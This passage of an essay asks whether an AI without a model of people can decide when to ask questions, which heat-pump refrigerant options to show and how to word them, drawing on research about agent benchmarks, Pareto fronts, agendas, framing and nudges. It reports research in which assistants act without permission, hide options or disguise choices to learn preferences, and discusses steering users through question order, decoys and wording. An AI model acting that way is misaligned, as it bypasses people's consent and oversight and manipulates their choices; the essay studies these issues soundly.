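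To get a manageable number of useful questions, the system has to rank its forks by importance. Gulati and colleagues have a simple model of when information is worth having that shows how much of this ranking is technical. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on a missing piece of information. They assume that the agent cannot undo those actions, so the value of getting the information at time t is limited:

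value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

A science-only AI could estimate C(t) from the structure of the project. It could infer that the compressor, pipes and safety valves all depend on the refrigerant, so it should ask about the refrigerant before designing them. But the value at the start is again the value of information, which depends on what people want.

If the system ranked decision points only by how many later steps depend on them, it might put the choice of screw thread above that of refrigerant, because hundreds of parts depend on the thread, even though nobody outside the factory cares about it. People can correct this by ranking the usual kinds of choice in advance, with refrigerants near the top and screw threads near the bottom. Their ranking will be least reliable for new kinds of choice, which research is especially likely to produce. The system could also learn from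 past answers which questions people consider worth their time, but then it would be building a human model.

### Can people supply the missing information?

Shah objects to leaving people out because useful behaviour takes many bits of information about what people want, and the system must get those bits from somewhere. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a system can produce a million working heat pumps and the householder would want only one of them, identifying that one takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

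The householder could supply the missing information by answering questions. Twenty questions are enough if each one halves the remaining designs, and a system can halve them without knowing anything about the householder. It can sort the designs by weight, ask whether she wants one from the lighter or the heavier half, and then do the same with noise or running cost. In this idealised case, a human model would save the householder time but isn't necessary. If the system knew that householders nearly always want one of the same thousand designs, it could usually finish in about ten questions.

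This answers Shah's objection only if the householder can say which half she prefers. She probably can for noise. For propane, she first has to understand what the choice would mean for her, and she may have had no preference about refrigerants until someone asked. Her answers also cover only the properties the system asks about, so a householder in 1930 could have answered any number of questions about her refrigerator without telling the system anything about ozone.

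### When the system knows more than the person

In the example with designs A and B, the system lacked one fact, which the householder could supply. Usually each side knows something the other does not. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a simple model of an AI assistant that can act, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether it may act. Both want the same outcome, but the assistant is unsure what the person prefers. When the action could turn out good or bad, the assistant does best to wait, provided that the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows.

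Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that she knows everything the assistant knows. In their main example a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has written a program that works properly on just one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which one. Not running the program is worth 0. Running it is worth:

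| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission but cannot say which program it has written. For a person with version 1.0, agreeing is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. For a person with version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so they agree. The average result over both cases is 1.

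The assistant can do better by asking less often. Suppose it runs the program for version 1.0 without permission, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only before running the program for version 2.0. A person who knows this policy can tell from the request that the program is for version 2.0. She refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has 2.0, so the result is worth 2.5 on average. The average over both programs is 1.75.

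The advantage disappears if the assistant can tell her which program it has written. It can then ask every time, and she will agree only when the program suits her computer, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best policies if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. They also prove that the assistant never needs to defer if the person can pass on everything she has observed.

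Between these extremes, giving the person more information can lead the assistant to ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, its best policy is to run one of its two programs without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send more messages can reduce how often it should defer, as long as it still cannot send everything.

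A science-only AI may know far more about refrigerants than it could explain to a householder. The game suggests that how often such a system should stop to ask depends on how well it can explain what it knows, so developers cannot design the trigger separately from the explanation. The game doesn't show that a system without a human model can work out when to skip a question. The assistant reached 1.75 only by using the payoff table, which describes what the person wants. A system without the table can simply ask every time and pass on what it knows, which is the best policy if it can pass on everything.

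The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that there is only one round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their surprising examples occur in practice. They add that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, so acting without permission can be undesirable even when it scores best. Developers therefore have a reason to make a system ask somewhat more often than the formula implies.

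### How well AI agents ask now

The best recent evidence on when AI systems ask questions comes from general-purpose agents. Pu and colleagues built a benchmark by taking tasks that agents could handle and removing a piece of information, such as the purpose of a report or the location of a file. The agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing information. Success below means that at least one of three attempts worked.

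| Model | Tool-use tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with the user | Coding tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Asking helped a good deal in most cases, though on the tool-use tasks no model matched its score with full instructions. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any. The models also asked more or less often depending on how available they were told the user was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. A person can therefore use one sentence to set how heavily the value-of-information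 rule counts the burden of being asked.

Timing seems to be harder. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at different points in a task. On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, close to the 80% they achieved with full instructions. Agents that learned it halfway through succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. Some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks, but it makes sense that an agent needs to know the goal first.

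When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, which is far too late for a question about the goal. Pu and colleagues tested the three models on tasks from the same simulated company and found the same order but much higher rates (87%, 79% and 32%), so the exact figures evidently depend on the set-up. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking.

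In Anthropic's study of real use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the simplest ones. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 13% are to clarify a vague request. So a current agent often recognises that there are several ways to go on. But Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments, and the data cannot show how many choices it made without mentioning them. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* still lists getting agents to pursue the right goals among the harder unsolved problems, and this depends on knowing when to stop and ask.

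None of these agents is a science-only AI, and nobody has measured how much of their ability to spot a missing detail comes from knowing what people usually want. The benchmarks also test something easier than recognising a value judgment. Each task has a correct answer that the simulated user knows, and Pu and colleagues deliberately leave out requests that have several valid readings. An agent that chooses a refrigerant without asking can still design a working heat pump, so the omission doesn't show up as a failed task the way picking the wrong file does.

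One of their smaller results may be the most relevant to a science-only AI. When they deleted a detail, agents sometimes noticed it was missing and asked for it. When they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong assumption and carried on. A request for a "safe" refrigerant is similarly vague, and a system could easily settle on a meaning for "safe" without noticing that it had made a choice.

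## Can it choose which options and trade-offs to show without a model of its audience?

A system that does not know what a householder means by "safe" could avoid guessing by showing her every refrigerant worth considering, with all the figures, and letting her choose. The best argument that this requires no model of humans is that "worth considering" has a purely mathematical definition.

### Dominance and near-ties

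One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Deleting every dominated option leaves the Pareto front. Someone who cares only about the listed attributes has no reason to choose a dominated option, however she weighs fire risk against climate impact, so the system can delete it without information about her priorities. The system needs only the preferred direction for each attribute, such as lower flammability, which developers can enter once for everyone.

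The test deletes good options over trivial differences if it is applied too strictly. In *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*, McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017) searched a database of 60 million chemical structures for gases that could replace today's refrigerants in small air conditioners. A little-studied compound called R-1132(E) beat propane on warming potential (1 against 3), energy efficiency (0.2% better) and cooling capacity per volume of gas (3.5% better), so a strict test on those attributes would delete propane. But when the researchers changed one estimated property of R-1132(E) and two other compounds by 2%, the simulated efficiency moved by 3 to 4%, far more than R-1132(E)'s 0.2% lead. They also saw little reason to accept the unknown risks of such a compound when propane performs about as well.

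Counting differences within the margin of error as ties solves this, and it requires only technical knowledge. Propane has two warming figures, 0.018 and 9.5, so the comparisons below treat all warming figures under 10 as equal. All four gases in the heat pump example are still on the front under that rule, and a system could show all four without modelling anyone.

### How the attributes choose the options

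The front changes if the table loses a column:

| Attribute left out | Gases that drop out | Gases left |
|---|---|---|
| Warming potential | R-1234yf | R-134a, propane, carbon dioxide |
| Flammability | R-134a, R-1234yf, carbon dioxide | Propane |
| Operating pressure | R-134a, R-1234yf, propane | Carbon dioxide |
| Share that becomes TFA | Propane | R-134a, R-1234yf, carbon dioxide |

Without flammability, propane matches or beats every other gas on all the remaining attributes, so the system would find no conflict and might not ask anyone. Each of the four gases drops out in at least one row, so whoever picks the attributes can remove any of them without deleting it directly. If the system compared exact figures instead of applying the near-tie rule, and used 9.5 for propane, omitting flammability would leave three gases instead of one.

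The same thing happens with a longer list. McLinden and colleagues give warming potential, simulated efficiency and simulated capacity for 28 refrigerants. Only three remain after a dominance test on those attributes: ammonia, R-32 and R-1141. Ammonia dominates both propane and R-1234yf, but it is toxic, and toxicity is not one of the three attributes. R-32 dominates R-410A, the usual refrigerant in small air conditioners when the study was published. Bacharach, a maker of gas detectors, lists R-410A as a gas that does not spread flame and R-32 as one with lower flammability, so adding flammability as an attribute would return R-410A to the list.

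Limits on what counts as a candidate have a similar effect. In a first search, McLinden and colleagues excluded compounds that were toxic or flammable or had a warming potential above 200, and finished with about a dozen. They searched again with no toxicity or flammability screens and a warming limit of 1,000, partly because a flammable gas might be acceptable in some uses, and finished with 27. R-32, with a warming potential of 677, could not have passed the first search. A science-only AI would have to get such limits from somewhere, and a householder looking at its menu would not see the options those limits had removed.

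Better science can sometimes improve the options a system offers, without any reference to people. In the team's idealised simulations, more efficient refrigerants tended to need bulkier equipment. When the team simulated realistic heat exchangers, this trade-off disappeared, and the best efficiency came from gases with 60 to 110% of R-410A's capacity. A system that stopped after the idealised simulations would have asked people to choose between efficiency and size when they could largely have both.

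### Fronts that nobody can read

Developers could try to take the choice of attributes out of anyone's hands by listing everything the system can compute. The trouble is that the front then grows very quickly. Suppose there are n options, each with a random, independent score between 0 and 1 on each of d attributes, and lower is better. If an option's scores are x₁ to x_d, the chance that any given rival beats it on all of them is their product. The chance that none of its n − 1 rivals does so is

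(1 − x₁x₂…x_d)^(n−1).

Averaging this over all possible scores and multiplying by n gives the expected size of the front. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, quote the standard approximation for large n:

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For 10,000 heat pump designs, the approximation and the exact average are:

| Attributes | Approximate front | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
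| 3 | 42 | 49 |
| 4 | 130 | 165 |
| 5 | 300 | 426 |
| 10 | 1,314 | 4,947 |

With ten attributes, nearly half of the designs remain, and the approximation is much too low. With enough attributes, the test deletes nothing. One design beats another on all d attributes with probability 1/2^d, and 10,000 designs form about 100 million ordered pairs, so with 27 attributes the expected number of dominated designs is below one. Ilienko and Jin prove that the test stops deleting designs at about 2.885 ln n attributes, where n is the number of designs. For 10,000 designs, that is between 26 and 27.

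Real attributes are rarely independent. If they were, 28 refrigerants with three attributes would leave a front of eight or nine. In McLinden and colleagues' data, only three remain, because ammonia does well on every attribute. Attributes can also conflict. If every design's scores add up to the same total, none can dominate another, since a design that is better on one attribute must be worse on another. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses such scores as an extreme test for programs that compute fronts. Products on sale are probably closer to this extreme than to independence, since manufacturers have little reason to keep making a heat pump that is worse than a rival in every way.

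### Shortening the list

A householder will not read 426 designs, so the presenter has to cut the list down. One method is clustering, which groups similar designs and shows one from each group, so it requires a measure of similarity. For example, a quiet design might produce 40 decibels and cost £5,600, a middling one 44 decibels and £5,300, and a louder one 45 decibels and £4,000. If the program adds up squared differences, the middling design is closer to the quiet one when price is counted in pounds, but closer to the louder one when price is counted in thousands of pounds. Programmers usually rescale each attribute so that its full range counts equally, but then one very expensive design makes all other price differences look small. Any choice of scale implies how much money people would consider equivalent to a given difference in noise.

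Another method is to look for a "knee", a point on the front where improving one attribute a little makes another much worse. Suppose three designs score (0, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 0) on two kinds of harm. The knee is (2, 2), which has the lowest weighted total for anyone who gives the first harm between 20% and 80% of the weight. Someone who gives it 90% should choose (0, 10). If people's weights are spread evenly, the knee suits 60% of them, but if half of them care almost exclusively about one harm, such as fire, it suits far fewer. Showing only the knee is therefore a guess about how people's priorities are distributed, even if the program finds it by geometry alone.

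Instead of guessing, an interactive program shows the householder two designs and asks which she prefers. It uses her answer to estimate how much weight she gives each attribute and to choose the next pair. If there are two attributes and each answer halves the range of possible weights, seven answers narrow that range to less than 1% of its original width. By then the program can predict most of her choices between heat pumps, so it has built a human model, though a narrow one that developers can delete afterwards.

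It may also be the wrong model. Many such programs assume that people minimise a weighted total. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result might prefer a design at (6, 6) to both (0, 10) and (10, 0). If the weights sum to 1, that design always has a total of 6, while one of the other two has a total of 5 or less, so no set of weights would select it.

Letting the householder narrow the list herself seems safer. She can ask for designs below 45 decibels, see what is left, and then add or relax limits. If each limit halves the list, six limits reduce 426 designs to about seven, and the program never has to infer what she wants. But she must understand the attributes well enough to set sensible limits, and she may not know what she would give up by limiting noise until she tries it.

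### The order of the questions

Even simple filtering gives power to whoever decides the order. Suppose a program asks about one drawback at a time, and the householder always says that she would rather avoid it if she can. After each answer, the program keeps only the gases that do best on that attribute. She gives the same honest answers throughout, but each gas can win:

| Order of questions | Gas left at the end |
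|---|---|
| Flammability, then pressure | R-134a |
| Flammability, then warming | Carbon dioxide |
| Pressure, then TFA | Propane |
| Pressure, then warming, then flammability | R-1234yf |

A program that asks about criteria in alphabetical order will start with flammability and pressure and recommend R-134a, the option that does the most damage to the climate. Nobody has steered the user, because nobody chose the order for its result. To steer the user, the presenter would have to predict the user's answers.

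Unfortunately, this prediction takes almost no knowledge of people. To compute the front, the system must already rank less flammable gases as better, which is enough to predict that the householder will want to avoid flammable ones. A system whose only model of people was which direction is better for each attribute could work out the whole table above. Its lack of psychological knowledge protects her from subtler methods, but protecting her from this one takes a fixed procedure, or a screen that lets her apply the filters in any order and undo them.

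Groups are open to a stronger version of the same influence. Suppose three owners of a shared building vote on a refrigerant:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | Propane | Carbon dioxide | R-1234yf |
| Owner 2 | Carbon dioxide | R-1234yf | Propane |
| Owner 3 | R-1234yf | Propane | Carbon dioxide |

Propane beats carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide beats R-1234yf, and R-1234yf beats propane, each by two votes to one. If the owners vote on two gases and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

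The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. In his setting, the options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, and at least three voters each prefer points closer to their own ideal. They vote sincerely, always backing whichever of two options they prefer. Unless there is a point that no other point can beat, which is rare when ideals are scattered, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The result fails in one dimension because the middle voter's ideal beats every other point.

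To build such a chain, the agenda setter has to know the voters' ideals. How far ahead they look also matters. Suppose a setter who wants propane puts it last, and the owners foresee that propane would beat carbon dioxide in the final vote but lose to R-1234yf. Owner 2 then votes for R-1234yf in the first round, although she prefers carbon dioxide, and R-1234yf wins. To get propane past owners who think ahead, the setter should have put carbon dioxide last.

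According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, in much of the theory the agenda setter has near-dictatorial power over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. But the paper notes that this theory covers only one type of agenda, and that committees and the US Congress often use others. When all the usual types are available, agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters.

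The best-known experiments grew out of a real vote, described in Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The two researchers belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those. From this vote and their later research, Plott and Levine conclude that controlling only the agenda can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, though they did not know how often this was so. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) considers the effect clearly established where committee members can hardly talk to one another, and leaves open whether it extends further. A research team that can discuss its refrigerants freely might therefore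 be harder to lead than a householder answering questions alone on a screen.

### Decoys

Adding an option to a menu can also change how attractive the others look. Suppose a householder is torn between a heat pump at 40 decibels and £5,000 and another at 50 decibels and £4,000. The seller adds a third at 42 decibels and £5,300. Nobody should want it, because the 40-decibel model is quieter and cheaper. But it may make the 40-decibel model look like a good deal and draw buyers away from the £4,000 one. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this decoy effect in choices between products such as cars, beers and restaurants.

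Many later experiments also found the effect, mostly when people compared options described by a few numbers. But in 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the products, and Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had trouble reproducing it. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people easily notice that it is worse than one option and do not already have a strong preference. Both conditions may well hold for a householder reading a table of unfamiliar figures for heat pumps.

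Here the Pareto front helps, because a decoy of this kind is a dominated option, so the system deletes it automatically, even if nothing about the effect was built in. But an exact dominance test will keep the 42-decibel model if it is also 200 grams lighter than its rival and weight is on the list. The test also doesn't remove an extreme option that makes another look moderate. A 35-decibel model at £7,000 belongs on the front, but it makes the £5,000 model the middle choice, and people often favour the middle. A system that shows the full front influences people this way by accident, but a presenter is steering them if it includes the £7,000 model because that will sell the £5,000 one.

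### Why a helpful assistant might hide options

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that showing the householder everything is not always best, even for an assistant that wants exactly what she wants. In these games, as in the partially observable off-switch game, a person and an assistant share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

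When the assistant knows nothing that she does not, it never needs to interfere. In one example, it installs software that works half the time, and she then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, she should not run the experiment, since its average value is −0.5. With the log, she can run it only when the software works, for an average of 0.5, so the assistant should switch the log on.

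The result changes when the assistant has private information that it cannot pass on. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of ten software versions, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of her computer. If it cannot send her a message but can remove entries from the list, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work. Much like deleting dominated refrigerants, this requires technical knowledge but no psychology.

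Emmons and colleagues add that the effect of hiding versions depends on whether she knows the assistant's policy. A list that omits some versions for unknown reasons gives her less information than the full list. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, she can also learn from the short list which versions are compatible. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies under which the assistant does not interfere, if interference is judged by its whole policy in this way. A heat pump menu can meet this standard quite easily by stating the attributes, the near-tie rule and any limits the system used. A householder who reads "flammability not considered" at least knows why propane is the only gas on the list.

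The assistant also doesn't need to interfere by removing options if it can tell the user everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible in practice, because communication takes effort and because people and AI systems may sometimes fail to understand each other.

Human error gives the assistant another reason to hide information, and this one does depend on a human model. A user has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects the better one to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that she picks the better setting with probability

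1 / (1 + e^(−β × perceived difference in value)),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. She makes more mistakes when the options seem close. The average results are:

| β | Full manual page | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

At a β of 1, the summary is slightly better because it stops her from being careless when the difference is only 1. At 0.1, she is so erratic that showing her when the difference is 7 helps more. The assistant needs an estimate of β, which describes how its reader makes decisions, to know whether to withhold the full page. Without that estimate, a presenter could follow a convention, such as giving the summary with a link to the full page, and would lose very little in this example if the convention were wrong.

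An assistant may also hide the truth to learn what someone wants. In another example, a user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later have to choose on her behalf between a machine built for graphics processors and one built for ordinary processors. Both machines on offer today are the ordinary kind, so the assistant can't learn from her choice which kind she prefers. Its best strategy is to disguise one of them as a graphics machine and see which she picks. It doesn't need to do this if the two can freely tell each other what they know. Similarly, an assistant could include in a householder's menu a gas that she cannot actually have, to find out how much she fears fire.

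Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The person saw one, and either the assistant or nobody saw the other. The assistant could hide products but could not send messages. When it saw none of the numbers, hiding any product lowered the average result, and hiding became more worthwhile as the assistant saw more of them. When it saw the numbers for two products and the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her, even though she had more information than the assistant did.

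The assistant did better by hiding less when users were more reliable, because hiding a product also wasted what the user knew about it. An assistant that misclassified a careful householder as careless would take the decision away from her, even if it was designed to help her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are withholding something and let them override it. On a refrigerant menu, a button could show every hidden gas and the rule that removed it.

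## Can options be described without swaying the choice?

Even when the list of options is complete, somebody has to choose the words that describe the gases to the householder. If a propane heat pump has a 1% chance of leaking during its lifetime, it also has a 99% chance of never leaking. Each statement implies the other, so engineering knowledge alone gives a system no reason to prefer either. But people may choose differently depending on which one they read, which psychologists call a framing effect.

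### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

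| Wording | Respondents | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives feels worth n^0.9. Saving 200 for certain then feels worth about 12% more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If n deaths feel as bad as n^0.9, then 400 certain deaths feel about 4% worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. The same slight curve therefore favours certainty in one wording and the gamble in the other. (The full theory also has people misjudge the weight of probabilities.)

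Barbara McNeil and colleagues found something similar for medical treatment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), they asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. The abstract gives no percentages, but *Puzzle*, a page on statistics.com, describes a similar experiment without naming its source. In that account, 84% chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survived the first month, compared with 50% after reading that 10% died.

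Two other changes in McNeil's study made surgery more attractive. One was to give life expectancy instead of the chance of surviving to various dates, although these are not quite the same information. The other was to name the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified. A presenter could hide propane's name by calling it "gas C", which would keep any prejudice against the name from affecting the householder's choice, but would also stop her from using what she knows about propane.

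The disease problem has held up well in replications, though the effect is usually smaller than in 1981. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries. They found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 in Many Labs, an earlier project with 6,344 participants. The volunteers were recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters were women, so the samples do not represent their countries. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the same survey, reports that 66% of people who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 37% of those who read about deaths. The gap is about 30 points, compared with 50 in the original study.

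The gap was 41 points in Australia and 19 in the Czech Republic. Knowing the audience would therefore help a presenter who wanted to exploit the wording, but the presenter could do so without that knowledge, because the effect has the same direction in both countries.

### What the description leaves out

The two wordings of the disease problem leave out different information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" doesn't say what happens to the other 200. Some researchers therefore doubt that the respondents were irrational, and several earlier experiments found that the effect disappeared when the descriptions were complete.

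In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested this on 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each choice was between a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. DeKay varied both the wording and which outcomes each description mentioned. The table shows how often people took the gamble in some of the conditions, with the disease wording standing for all four scenarios.

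| Certain option mentions | Gamble mentions | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good side only | Both sides | 24% | 26% |
| Both sides | Both sides | 25% | 35% |
| Bad side only | Both sides | 35% | 48% |
| Good side only | Bad side only | 11% | 21% |
| Bad side only | Good side only | 62% | 82% |

The classic experiment compares the 24% at the top left with the 48% in the third row. When both descriptions were complete, the gap fell from 24 points to 10, so more than half of the effect came from what the descriptions left out. A presenter who mentions only the good side of one option and the bad side of the other has far more influence. The share taking the gamble ranged from 11% to 82%, even though none of the descriptions contained a false statement.

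This is encouraging for a science-only AI, because checking that a description is complete is mostly arithmetic. If 200 of 600 people survive, the system can work out that 400 do not, and a rule can require it to print both numbers. The remaining 10 points are harder. In one model that fits DeKay's data well, "400 people will not be saved" has only about a quarter of the negative weight of "no people will be saved". "Not saved" and "die" are logically equivalent here, so the system would need to learn from people that "not saved" sounds milder. Writing "200 people will be saved and 400 will die" would avoid the milder phrase, but DeKay did not test that combination.

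### How reliable are nudges?

Researchers use the term "nudges" for ways to influence a choice without removing options or changing prices. Nudges include wording, reminders, page layout and defaults (the options people get if they do nothing). How well they work matters here because a presenter that knows nothing about its audience could still try a standard nudge without knowing whether it would work.

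Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 measured effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that journals publish successful nudges much more readily than failures. They used a method that averages over several statistical models of this bias:

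| Type of nudge | Average before adjustment | Average after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as simpler labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |

For structure, plausible values ranged from 0 to 0.43, so the evidence was inconclusive. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found an average effect near zero in their own reanalysis, but made an exception for defaults.

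Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues themselves found large differences between studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the corrected averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Under that assumption, researchers must have hidden many nudges that backfired. But the same data could arise if most nudges do almost nothing and a few work well. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all.

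This objection seems right, and the variation in effects is more informative than the average. In the model used by Maier and colleagues, a nudge picked at random has an average effect of 0.04. According to Replication Index's calculation, the nudges with a positive true effect average 0.26. Someone who could predict which nudges would work, and used only those, would therefore be about six times as effective as someone who picked at random. Some of that knowledge is about the technique or the setting rather than the audience, but all of it helps to predict choices. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a wider collection that includes financial incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after adjustment for publication bias, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

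For energy choices, there is even less reason to think a generic nudge would persuade people to buy a heat pump. After adjusting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Defaults are more worrying. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 results from 73,675 people. When the choice was between yes and no, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. They found no sign that researchers had left small effects unpublished, though they warned that their test for this is unreliable when results vary this much. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a famous case in which 86% of new employees joined a pension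 plan when it was the default and about half did when it was not.

But even defaults have uneven effects. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues also note that designers of defaults often misjudge how large the effects will be. These designers are human and have as much everyday knowledge of people as anyone, so a general model of people evidently does not guarantee good predictions. Someone who wanted to steer a particular audience would probably find a record of its responses to earlier defaults more useful.

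In the studies, defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both could easily apply to a scientific AI. People may assume that a pre-selected gas is the expert's choice. And if the system draws up a design around R-1234yf before it asks, that gas is a default even if no box on the form is ticked.

### Influence without prediction

Defenders of nudging, including Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, often argue that influence is unavoidable. Some option has to come first in a list, and a risk has to be worded somehow. This is a good argument that no description is perfectly neutral. Some people go further and conclude that a responsible presenter must predict how each wording will influence people, since otherwise the presenter will influence them without knowing how.

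That doesn't follow. Suppose that describing a heat pump involves ten choices of wording, each of which moves acceptance of propane up or down by 2 points. A presenter that makes these choices by tossing coins will usually shift acceptance by about 2 × √10, or 6 points, either way. A presenter that aims to sell propane, and can predict the effect of each choice, can raise acceptance by 20 points. The random presenter still has an influence, but it is smaller and serves no goal. The gap grows with the number of choices, because the random total rises only with the square root of that number.

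A presenter's ignorance of its audience is still weak protection, because a single well-known trick can have a large effect. In the original disease problem, a presenter that tossed a coin to choose between the two wordings would get 47% of people to choose the certain programme, on average. A presenter that wanted people to choose that programme could get 72% by describing the outcomes as lives saved, and would need to know only that this wording favours it. It is safer to give the presenter no choice of wording.

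Coin tosses also treat people unequally. On average they favour neither wording, but each householder sees only one, and whether she gets a heat pump may depend on the toss. If 72% of people choose certainty under one wording and 22% under the other, at least 50% would choose differently depending on the wording they saw. In the pandemic survey, at least about 30% would.

The system could put both versions to the same person at different times. If her answers agree, the wording probably did not decide her choice, although she may simply remember what she chose before. If they conflict, she has no settled preference, and the system can show her the two answers side by side. Comparing them requires no human model. Asking twice doubles the number of questions, so it makes sense only for important decisions, and it cannot reveal which of her answers, if either, is the real one.

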